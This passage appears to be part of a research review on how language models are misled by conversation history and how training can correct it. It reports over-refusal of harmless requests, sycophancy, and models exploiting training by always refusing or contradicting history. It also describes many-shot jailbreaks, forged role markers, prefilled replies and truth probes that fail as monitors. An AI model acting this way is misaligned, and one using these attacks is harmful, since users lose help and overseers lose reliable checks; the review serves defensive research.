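Dokme and Heck studied eight open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using booking dialogues from two collections. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the place where the user had stated a value with activations from a matching dialogue with a different value. The models then gave the substituted value 58 to 67% of the time, up from 9 to 12%. The models evidently retrieve a value from the place where the user mentioned it.

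To test whether outdated mentions cause ordinary errors, Dokme and Heck had two of the models talk to a simulated user. Qwen2.5 7B searched with a value the user had replaced in 29 of 753 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 121 of 884. Hiding the outdated mention corrected 59% of Qwen's errors and 39% of Llama's, compared with 10% and 7% for hiding a random passage of the same length. Hiding the outdated mention made at most about 1% of correct searches wrong, whereas hiding the current mention did so for 90% of Qwen's and 84% of Llama's.

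The outdated mention therefore caused many, but not all, of these errors. The method helps diagnose the errors but doesn't provide a fix, because the researchers had to mark the outdated mention themselves.

One paper describes the model's task in three steps. New messages add information without erasing the old (append), the model selects what currently applies (select), and the selected information has to reach its action (deploy). To test selection, the researchers wrote pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values but had different final cues about which one applied. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly in both dialogues of a pair 2.7% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 72% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so Qwen was probably choosing the same value in both dialogues.

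Models can also recognise a requirement but fail to act on it. In a separate analysis, Qwen2.5 7B left 687 requirements out of its searches. It favoured a wrong value in only 38 of these cases. In 197 others, it recognised the requirement and did not favour a wrong value. The remaining cases were unclear, or the model had not registered the requirement. When the researchers added just the name of the missing requirement to the search, the model filled in the right value in 93% of the 197 cases. Part of this success comes from how the researchers selected the cases, since they had sorted them with a similar test. Still, the result fits Varshney and Yadav's finding that a model can list the current rules correctly and then follow a withdrawn one.

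### How old values win

To study selection more closely, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models successive values for the same item, such as a user's preferred diet, and asked for the current one. When the models answered with an old value, a probe at the point of the answer still assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5 7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, among 21 candidates.

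Dokme and Heck's probes identified a requirement's value only 18 to 31% of the time just before the model acted. Timing probably explains the difference from Guo and colleagues' result, since their question had already named the item. When Dokme and Heck named the requirement first, their probes identified its value 62 to 94% of the time.

If the current value is available, something else must be favouring the old ones. Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention going to old values:

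old-value share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to current value)

In Qwen this share was 19 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for length. To test whether attention was the cause, they took 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong and wrote versions it got right, in which the earlier values belonged to other items. They then copied parts of the network's activity from the successful run into the failed one. If g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one, then

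recovery = 100 × (g after copying − g failed) / (g successful − g failed)

Copying the old values' keys, which attention uses to find those values, gave a recovery of 49. Copying the current value's key gave −21, meaning it made the error worse. The old values were attracting attention they should not have received.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why numbers matter. Suppose the current value has an attention score a points higher than each of k old values, and the model copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Then

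P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−a))

With the invented value a = 2, the model gives the current value 88% of the time when there is one old value, 48% when there are eight and 10% when there are sixty-four. Each old value has little effect alone, but many together outweigh the current one. The number of old values should make no difference, because only the latest value applies.

Fixing selection once may not be enough. In Pythia 160M, a very small model, replacing the key of the update corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

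### The geometry of habit

A history can also sway a model's general behaviour. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how far refusals, sycophancy and wrong answers to trivia questions persist from one reply to the next. For each behaviour they calculated

persistence = P(present | present in the last reply) + P(absent | absent in the last reply)

If the last reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of its last reply would score 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A model that always repeated the behaviour in its last reply would score 2.

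The researchers also separately averaged the activations at the start of replies that showed the behaviour and replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. They used three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters and two datasets per behaviour. In the main test, each question resembled the one before it. The persistence figures for each dataset are averages over the models.

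| Behaviour | Persistence, similar questions | Persistence, shuffled questions | Angle, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.09 and 1.04 | 34–67° |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.12 and 1.06 | 15–28° |
| Wrong answers | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 6–14° |

Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between angle and persistence was 0.78. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to leave the one it is in.

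With shuffled questions, the angles hardly changed but most of the persistence disappeared, so a wide angle doesn't make a behaviour persist by itself. The points also cluster by behaviour, so the correlation mainly reflects that refusals are both more distinct and more persistent than wrong answers.

Some of the persistence may come from the questions rather than the history. If two neighbouring questions are both dangerous, a model with no memory would refuse both. Simhi and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing replies to the same question after different earlier replies. The sums then lay between 1.03 and 1.20, with 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the check used only questions that had received both kinds of reply, but they suggest that the history has a real and much smaller effect.

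### When a probe for truth reverses

Probes can become unreliable in long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation, written by another model, in which the assistant makes mystical claims about chakras. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it gave false answers higher truth scores than correct ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%.

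The model had not necessarily lost its knowledge. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings flipped with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to the role the conversation gave it. A monitor that relied on such a probe could fail in exactly the cases where the history had misled the model. This is less of a concern for the probes that read current and old values, because the researchers trained them on the same kind of dialogue and supported their readings with interventions.

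### Teaching selection

These results suggest that training should teach models to select from the history rather than erase it. Erasing it would also be undesirable, since a user who changes a table booking from four people to six may later want to go back to four. Teaching a model to pay less attention to all earlier turns would be too crude, because many correct searches failed when the current mention was hidden.

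Training conversations should probably leave several turns between a correction and the question that depends on it, and mention the old value again in between. In Guo and colleagues' tests, moving a mention of an old value closer to the question raised Qwen's old-value answers from 15% to 37%, even though the text marked the value as no longer current. Some questions should ask for the old value, so that the model can't succeed by always ignoring it. The score should depend on what the model does, because a model can identify the right value and still leave it out of its answer.

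Developers can train on replies alone or, as in activation consistency training, on the activations. Training on activations calls for care because Lampinen and colleagues found in their tests that pushing activations in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### From small models to frontier models

None of these researchers examined the internals of a frontier model. The most general point, that later messages can't change earlier computations, holds for any model with the standard architecture. Frontier models probably share this property, though their developers don't publish their designs in full.

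Behaviour gives some indication of what happens inside the network. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted the recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, and that over 97% of wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. According to *Unable to Forget* (2025), errors shift from recent values to much older ones as updates accumulate. But the best models can now handle simple updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 trials, while GPT-5 made no mistakes.

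Harder histories still cause failures. Guo and colleagues asked for the current state of a warehouse or a software release after a log of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state. These failures may have a different cause from those in small models, since a model that traces 2,048 steps can also lose its place. Reasoning models can write the current value again before they answer, which may change how much attention the old values get.

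The evidence on habits is more limited. Simhi and colleagues could measure only the behaviour of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found persistence between 0.99 and 1.40, but had to leave out refusals because filters outside the models interfered.

The effect of model size also varies. Dokme and Heck's larger models were much better at selecting the valid value. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the probe's readings changed most in the 27-billion-parameter model, less in the 12-billion one and hardly at all in the 4-billion one. A larger model may be both better at finding the current table size and more easily drawn into a role.

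## Training trials: good replies after bad histories

A model trained only on coherent conversations never has to disagree with what came before. The simplest remedy is to train it on conversations where it should disagree. Researchers put an error or bad conduct in the history, add the reply the model should give next, and train the model only on that reply.

### Which words count

Suppose a user asks what 17 crates cost at 6 euros each, and the history contains a wrong answer. A training example might look like this:

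| Part of the example | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First question | What do 17 crates cost at 6 euros each? | No |
| Planted answer | 112 euros. | No |
| Second question | How much is that with half off? | No |
| Target reply | 17 × 6 is 102, not 112, so with half off the crates cost 51 euros. | Yes, every word |

The loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model finds the target text improbable. If h is everything before the target reply, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of that reply, then

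loss = −[log P(r₁ | h) + log P(r₂ | h, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | h, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

The model reads the planted 112 as part of h, but the sum leaves out that answer, so the model isn't trained to produce it. If the sum included the planted answer, the model would learn to answer the first question with "112 euros" and correct itself afterwards.

In a side experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model on some of the bad replies, hoping it would learn to tell invented assistant turns from real ones. The method worked very well against attacks, and the model's other test results looked good, but the researchers considered it too dangerous because the model might also have been learning the bad behaviour.

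*Reflective Recovery* (2026) gets the good replies needed for training from the model itself. It cuts off a failed solution partway, has the model continue it several times, and keeps only the continuations that reach the right answer. *PALADIN* (2025) trains agents that use tools, adding to the usual loss on successful runs a second loss on only the steps where the agent recovers from an error.

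### Fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples of three kinds. The first kind was many-shot jailbreaks, in which an assistant insulted the user 8 to 65 times or answered 8 to 49 harmful questions. Each example ended with a polite reply or a refusal, and only this last reply counted towards the loss. Half of these jailbreaks used the model's real role markers. The other half put the whole invented dialogue inside the user's message with made-up markers, as might happen if the software removed the real ones.

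The second kind was ordinary conversations, where every assistant turn counted because all were good. The researchers included the third kind, number sequences whose rule the model had to work out from examples, to protect in-context learning.

They then tested the model with up to 48 harmful examples before the final question. Two of the four test sets came from sources they had not used in training. Two judge models classified each reply as appropriate or not, and the table shows the average of their results.

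| Attack at full length | Appropriate replies before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as in training | 55% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78.5% | 96% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 98.5% |

Removing the real role markers, without training, also stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful questions, but the model still insulted the user in more than half of the attacks with insults. The researchers suspect that a model this small partly fails to understand unfamiliar markers, so removing the real ones may protect larger models less.

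### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

The power law for many-shot jailbreaks becomes a straight line when both sides are logarithms. Leaving out the constant K, and writing "surprise" for the average −log P of a harmful reply after n examples,

log(surprise) = log C − α × log n

A defence can raise the intercept, log C, or flatten the slope, α. If the model gives in once its surprise falls to s, the attacker needs

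n* = (C / s)^(1/α)

examples. The table uses invented values with s = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%.

| C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0.1 | about 1.1 billion |

Halving α lengthens the attack far more than doubling C does, and at α = 0.1 the attack wouldn't fit into any model's input.

Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning had raised only the intercept, but Ackerman and Panickssery's flattened the slope. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. For the two new sources of harmful questions, it became slightly positive, so more examples made a harmful reply a little less likely. It stayed negative only for the harmful questions from the training source, at −0.011. The researchers estimate from that figure that jailbreaks would begin again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This was four times their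 model's input limit, but many models now accept longer inputs.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one by Anil and colleagues because their training data included attacks with made-up role markers. Without those attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The number of examples may also matter. Their training and testing both used a few dozen, whereas Anil and colleagues used hundreds, so a curve that is flat up to 48 examples might still change slope beyond that. Ackerman and Panickssery reply that the earlier study saw no change of slope at greater lengths, but the models in that study had not had this training.

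After training, the model refused harmful requests at least as often as before but refused fewer harmless ones that looked dangerous, so it had not become more cautious in general. It also learned the pattern of ones and zeros from up to 64 examples as well as the original model did, which shows that the training had not simply taught it to ignore examples.

The one warning sign came from long, ordinary conversations in which the earlier context mattered. When the judges saw both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The researchers attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw the replies separately, they rated both models' as equally appropriate. But the comparison can't rule out that the fine-tuned model also used the earlier conversation less.

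### Reinforcement learning with planted errors

If software can check an answer, nobody has to write the good reply. Nam and colleagues, whose tests of planted errors are described earlier, used such checks to train three small models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question after an error in the history and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. They also tried preference training, which gives the model a better and a worse reply to the same message and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions without planted errors.

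The researchers trained models on either school science questions (ARC) or questions about what people think and feel (ToMBench), and also tested them on datasets they had not been trained on. When the earlier errors came from the assistant, the models' accuracy was on average 43% higher than the control's in relative terms after reinforcement learning (roughly 16 percentage points) and 34% higher after preference training. When the errors came from the user, the relative gains were 60% (roughly 20 percentage points) and 35%.

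The averages hide large differences between tests. The table shows accuracy after three wrong assistant replies, averaged over the three models. The last column shows baseline accuracy with no history, before any training.

| Test | Trained without planted errors | Trained with planted errors | No-history baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (source used in training) | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| Broad knowledge (new) | 30% | 32% | 46% |
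| Difficult science (new) | 13% | 25% | 28% |
| Thoughts and feelings (source used in training) | 41% | 70% | 50% |
| Social situations (new) | 52% | 62% | 58% |
| People's motives (new) | 26% | 59% | 55% |

The training transferred well to new social questions but poorly to broad knowledge, where it recovered about 2 of the 16 points lost because of the errors. After training, the models scored above the baseline on the social tests, so they had probably also improved at the questions themselves.

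Losses were few and small. The largest, about 4 points, occurred when Qwen3 4B answered the broad knowledge questions after a wrong suggestion from the user. Qwen3 4B was the strongest of the three models, and errors had lowered its score on that test relatively little to begin with.

One of the control models, Qwen2.5 3B, became much more trusting. Before training, it answered 72% of the school science questions correctly after a wrong suggestion from the user. It scored 14% after reinforcement learning without planted errors and 92% after reinforcement learning with them. The drop is consistent with clean training data teaching over-trust, but the same clean training raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 57% to 68% and hardly changed Qwen3 4B's.

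Training models to resist planted errors did not make them much better at correcting their own. Nam and colleagues let each model attempt the same question three times without telling it whether its answers were right. In five of six comparisons, models trained by reinforcement learning with planted errors scored at most 2 points higher than the control after three attempts. The exception was Gemma, which gained 8 points on difficult science. The researchers explain that their training helps a model keep its existing abilities when the history is misleading. A model that gets a question wrong without any planted error may not be able to solve it at all.

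### Recovering from flawed reasoning

A reasoning model can also go wrong in the text it writes before its reply. This text comes after the user's message, so it isn't part of the history, but rejecting a line of thought that appears to be the model's own is similar to disregarding a bad history.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by testing how four open reasoning models continued from the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning about harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell by 36% on average, and from 72% to 35% for the largest model. Starting from a stronger model's reasoning made replies safer, so the models mostly continued in the direction of the reasoning they were given.

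The researchers then used such beginnings in reinforcement learning. For harmful requests they planted reasoning that headed towards compliance. For harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), they planted reasoning that headed towards refusal. The reward depended only on the final reply, and training adjusted only the text after the planted part. About half of these requests had planted reasoning, up to 500 words long. The training data also included mathematics problems with nothing planted. These are the results for a model based on Llama 8B:

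| Test | Before training | Trained without planted reasoning | Trained with planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe replies | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| The same, after planted unsafe reasoning | 45% | 79% | 99% |
| Disguised harmful requests: safe replies | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous: helpful replies | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 81% | 82% | 84% |

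The disguised requests in the test came without planted reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the situation the model had practised. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this model refuse more harmless requests, but training with both kinds of flaw did not. If a model trained only on unsafe beginnings, it could score well by always becoming more cautious. Including overcautious beginnings means that this strategy would lower its score.

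### Fixed errors and the model's own

A planted flaw from another model may not resemble the mistakes a model makes itself, so *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects unsafe reasoning from the model being trained. A second model monitors the reasoning as it appears and marks where it becomes unsafe. The software cuts the text there and stores it, and reinforcement learning later restarts from the stored text. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the collection changes with the model.

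They compared this with Peng and colleagues' method on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On disguised harmful requests, Qwen3 8B gave safe replies 83% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 80% after training with fixed flaws, and 95% after training with its own flaws. The fixed flaws did not help this model. However, Peng and colleagues report a rise from 81% to 91% for the smaller Qwen3 4B with fixed flaws, so how well their method works may depend on the details of the training.

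Models still struggle to recover from subtle flaws. In one test, the harmful aim enters the reasoning gradually and seems less serious than it is. After training on their own failures, two models recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with 2% and 10.5% after training with fixed flaws. The remaining failures are worrying for conversations too, because gradual escalation misleads a model in much the same way.

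Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of over-discounting. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems it almost always solved. Reinforcement learning compares good attempts with bad ones, so it has little to work with when nearly every attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the spread of the rewards is

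√(p × (1 − p))

This is 0.22 at p = 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = 50%. The researchers therefore took the model's rare failures, cut each one off at a point where the model would still recover about half the time, and started training from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%.

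They then gave the original and the trained model the first 30% of a wrong or a correct solution to 131 problems.

| Start of the solution | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| From a wrong solution | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| From a correct solution | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The trained model resisted bad beginnings better but made less use of good ones. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, and on these problems it was, since about half of the original model's attempts were wrong. Based on the figures in the table, the trained model does better overall if more than about 36% of the beginnings are wrong. In a conversation where nine out of ten earlier answers are right, the training would do more harm than good.

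### Has the model learned to spot the planted error?

A model trained this way may not have learned to judge its history. If the planted answer is wrong in every training example, the model can improve its score by never repeating an answer from the history. It could also learn to recognise the wording of the planted text and then fail when a real user makes the same mistake in other words.

One result from Nam and colleagues fits this suspicion. Gemma 2 2B answered only 14% of the difficult science questions correctly when the history contained no errors. After training with planted errors, it answered 34% correctly when three wrong replies came first. A model that avoided the planted option and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. One score can't prove that Gemma did this. Its 14% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have failed to give a usable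 answer to many questions and later learned to give one. Still, a model that does so much better after errors than without them may be using the errors as clues.

Peng and colleagues checked whether their model merely reacted to the point where the planted reasoning stopped, in which case it should have changed course immediately. When the model reconsidered, it first did so in the first quarter of its own text only 31% of the time, and in the last quarter 12% of the time. On disguised harmful requests with nothing planted, it reconsidered in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the control. Training with planted reasoning from a different family of models worked equally well. These results are good evidence that the model wasn't just reacting to where the planted text ended or to one model's style. But the planted reasoning in training always pointed the wrong way, so the results don't show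 whether the model would also abandon sound planted reasoning.

### Mixing good and bad histories

A simple calculation shows how the mixture affects what a model learns. Take questions with four options, and suppose the model has no idea of the answer. If w is the share of planted answers that are wrong, three possible habits give these results:

| Habit | Chance of a correct answer | If w = 100% | If w = 75% | If w = 10% |
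|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the planted answer | 1 − w | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Ignore it | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Choose one of the others | w/3 | 33% | 25% | 3% |

When every planted answer is wrong, training rewards the model for contradicting the history. When 75% are wrong, the planted answer is no better than a random choice, and the model gains nothing by repeating or avoiding it. When only 10% are wrong, which is probably closer to ordinary conversation, a model that can't solve the question should repeat the planted answer, while one that can should rely on its own work. Training data therefore needs many good histories and enough bad ones to make checking worthwhile.

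Training on good histories can't replace training on bad ones. When Peng and colleagues planted only safe reasoning, the model was less safe than after training with nothing planted, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the planted text. Planting unsafe reasoning before every harmful request worked less well than planting it before half of them, because the model did not learn to start reasoning safely by itself. Planting it before a larger share of them also made the model less helpful with harmless requests.

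The best mixture may depend on the task. When Kim and colleagues added ordinary problems that the model could not yet solve reliably, average accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 44.5% for training on flawed beginnings alone. They suggest that the added problems soon became too easy to teach the model much. Those problems had no beginnings, so the experiment doesn't show how correct beginnings would have affected accuracy. Balanced persuasion training, which rewards a model for accepting good corrections as well as for resisting bad ones, addresses that question more directly.

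Developers could write each training conversation in two versions that differ only in whether the earlier formula is correct, like the paired gravel histories in the experiment proposed above. Here, though, the target reply would also point out the error when the formula is wrong. Since the histories would otherwise be identical, the model would have to check the formula to decide whether to correct the user.

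## Training trials: matching the answer given without the history

The training methods described so far need someone to write the good reply or software to check it, but often the model can supply the reply itself. If it answers the gravel question correctly in a fresh conversation, developers can save that answer, the no-history baseline, and train the model to give it after the long history too.

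### Training on the clean reply

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call this approach consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a request, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2. The wrapped prompt adds text that should not affect the response, such as the user's remark that they like the answer 5. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the wrapped prompt might place it inside a role-play or a long list of harmless requests.

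Training then takes three steps:

1. The model replies to the clean prompt.
2. The developers attach this reply to the wrapped prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model on the result, using the loss from the previous section. The wrapped prompt takes the place of the history h, and only the reply counts.

The model learns to reply as it would without the wrapping. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

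Training against one kind of cue can also make a model less sensitive to others. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced this form of training, tested nine kinds of biased reasoning and found that training on one reduced the other eight.

Using the model's own replies avoids training it on worse ones. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy with replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90% to 66%. When they used Gemini's own replies, the score fell only to 89%. In the jailbreak tests, replies from the previous Gemini model did no comparable harm, so a small age difference between the models may not matter much.

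### Matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues also tried to make the model process the two prompts alike, a variant they call activation consistency training. If a(t, l) stands for the activations at token position t and layer l, then

loss = average over t and l of ‖a_new(t, l; wrapped) − a_old(t, l; clean)‖²

Here a_new holds the activations on the wrapped prompt from the model in training, and a_old holds the activations on the clean prompt from a fixed copy of the original model. The double bars denote the distance between these two lists of numbers, so the loss is 0 when they are equal.

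The two prompts differ in length, so the method compares only the tokens they share at the end. Training on every position proved unstable. In a conversation, the natural shared ending would be the current user message, because the history comes before it.

As a preliminary check, the researchers copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%, which suggested that activations were reasonable to train on.

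### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The jailbreak tests used two sets of disguised harmful requests (ClearHarm and WildguardTest) and two sets of harmless requests that look dangerous (XSTest and WildJailbreak).

| Measure | Before training | Trained on clean replies | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
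| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.5% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | 1.9% | 26.9% | 4.8% |
| User's wrong suggestion resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training on clean replies stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Every jailbreak example ended in a refusal, so refusing more often was an easy way to reduce the loss. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, which is standard practice, would reduce these needless refusals. They also report that milder training settings led to fewer of them but smaller safety gains.

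The figures for harmless requests are rough, because the two sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest, since few of their requests resemble harmful ones.

The gain against sycophancy was small because the model already resisted most wrong suggestions. Gemma 2 27B had more room to improve. It went from 70% to 80% after training on clean replies, and to 82% after training on activations.

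In all of these tests, the misleading material was in the same prompt as the request, with no conversation before it, so the results can't show whether the model would also disregard a claim from several turns ago.

### Twenty rejections in a row

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later tried consistency training on conversations of up to 20 turns. The user in these conversations keeps rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers without giving a reason, and the model's replies come to resemble emotional distress. The researchers made the training targets by sampling replies from the original model and editing their tone to fit the conversation.

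Training on these replies brought the measured frustration close to zero. Three variants that matched the network's internal activity made the frustration worse. The first result is the best evidence here that consistency training can work on a long history, but the test measured tone, and the rejections contained no claims that the model could wrongly accept.

In another test, which resembles a many-shot jailbreak, the researchers put up to 32 harmless facts about a person, such as Hitler, before a question, and the model tended to adopt that person's identity. They then trained the model to give the reply it would have given without the facts. This training used only facts about Hitler, but afterwards the model adopted none of the 44 identities they tested, 43 of which were not in the training.

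Matching activations also failed against attackers who write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial". This is probably because the forged words come after the text the two prompts share, so the activations on that text already match and there is nothing to train. Training on clean replies stopped all of these attacks.

### Single-turn anchors

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. Contextual inertia is the paper's term for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user adds or corrects facts.

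In one example, a user wants to know the total cost of John's physical therapy. He went twice a week for 6 weeks, for 2 hours each time. Before the user gives a price, the model invents insurance that covers 80% of the cost. When the user says that an hour costs $125, the untrained model correctly calculates $3,000, then deducts the insurance and answers $600. After training, the model answers $3,000 given the same history.

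The training conversations come from school mathematics problems that GPT-4o split into pieces. In some, the user supplies the pieces one at a time. In others, the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong numbers and then corrects them. The researchers merge all the correct information from the user into a single prompt, F, and compare it with the conversation, H. They keep a conversation only if

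P(correct answer | F) > P(correct answer | H)

This selects cases where the model does better without the history.

During training, the model writes eight replies to the last message of each conversation. Each reply r₁ … rₙ receives the reward

R = V + S/8

V is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. S is the single-turn anchor:

S = [P₀(r₁ | F) × P₀(r₂ | F, r₁) × … × P₀(rₙ | F, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

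P₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to each token given the merged prompt. S is therefore high for a reply that the original model would be likely to give to that prompt. A reply that deducts insurance has a lower S, because the merged prompt doesn't mention insurance.

The algorithm reinforces replies that score above their group's average. With a weight of 1/8 on S, a correct reply always scores above the average if at least one of the eight replies is wrong. S also helps when all eight are wrong, because V is then the same for every reply and gives the model nothing to learn from.

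The table shows average accuracy over three tests: mathematics in pieces, programming in pieces, and mathematics with corrections.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With single-turn anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, added about 9 points on average, and the anchor added about 4 more. Accuracy on mathematics problems given in full in a single message hardly changed.

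The training data contained only mathematics, but the models also improved at programming. Qwen3 4B went from solving 37% of the programming tasks to 55%, compared with 47% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The other three models gained between 3.6 and 6.5 points.

The anchor may be most useful where no answer key exists. A version that left V out of the reward did about as well as the full method, although the researchers still needed correct answers to select the conversations. When they skipped that selection too, the version without V matched ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key on the same data.

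### How much harm earlier replies do

Chen and colleagues trace 70 to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier replies. They had GPT-4o read failed conversations and choose one of three causes for each: an error in an earlier reply, an earlier reply that seemed correct but was misleading, or an error only in the last reply.

This share is probably too high for conversations in general. The researchers picked problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once, which excludes many cases where the model can't do the calculation. GPT-4o also judged the causes afterwards, and nobody checked whether the final answer would have been right without the faulty reply. Average scores rose only slightly in the experiment described earlier that replaced every assistant reply with "Acknowledged".

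In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on Qwen2.5 7B and found larger effects. They replayed conversations, keeping the user messages but deleting all earlier assistant replies.

| Task | With earlier replies | Without earlier replies | Whole instruction at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
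| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% |

The scoring differed slightly between the first two columns and the last, so the comparison is approximate. On these figures, the model's own replies account for roughly three fifths of the loss in mathematics and tool calls, but only about a fifth in database queries. This test is better evidence than GPT-4o's classification because the researchers removed the suspected cause and measured the result.

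Their training method, also called MAIGO, uses this check as a training target. The model writes a reply after the full conversation. The method then compares the probability of each next token given the full conversation with its probability given only the user's messages, and adjusts the model to bring the two closer. At the last turn, the prompt with only the user's messages also restates the whole task. One training step in five uses complete instructions, so that the model can still handle them.

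After 100 training steps with each method, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy in conversations rose from 52.8% to 55.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 57.6% with single-turn anchors and 66.1% with MAIGO. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on the last turn, accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with the full method, so training on earlier replies seems to help too.

The comparison may understate how well the anchors work. With this method, the same model reached 86% on multi-turn mathematics in Chen and colleagues' own tests but only 77% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, even though it started from a higher score in the latter. The two groups used different training data and different simulated users.

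### Does the trained model still use good replies?

A model could score well on these tests by ignoring all its earlier replies. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the previous reply. Before training, the resemblance was equally strong whether the history had led to a right or a wrong answer. After training, it stayed strong for histories that had led to a right answer but became much weaker for those that had led to a wrong one.

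The researchers conclude that the model still benefits from good histories. But a model that ignored its earlier replies and solved every problem from scratch would produce the same pattern, because two correct solutions to the same problem usually look alike. A better test would include an earlier result that is useful and hard to work out again.

They also had the models summarize very long documents given over several turns. After training, three of the four models covered more of the content, and the fourth covered about as much as before. This is good evidence that the models still use what the user has supplied, but it doesn't show whether they still use their own earlier responses when those are sound.

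### Preferring the reply from a shorter history

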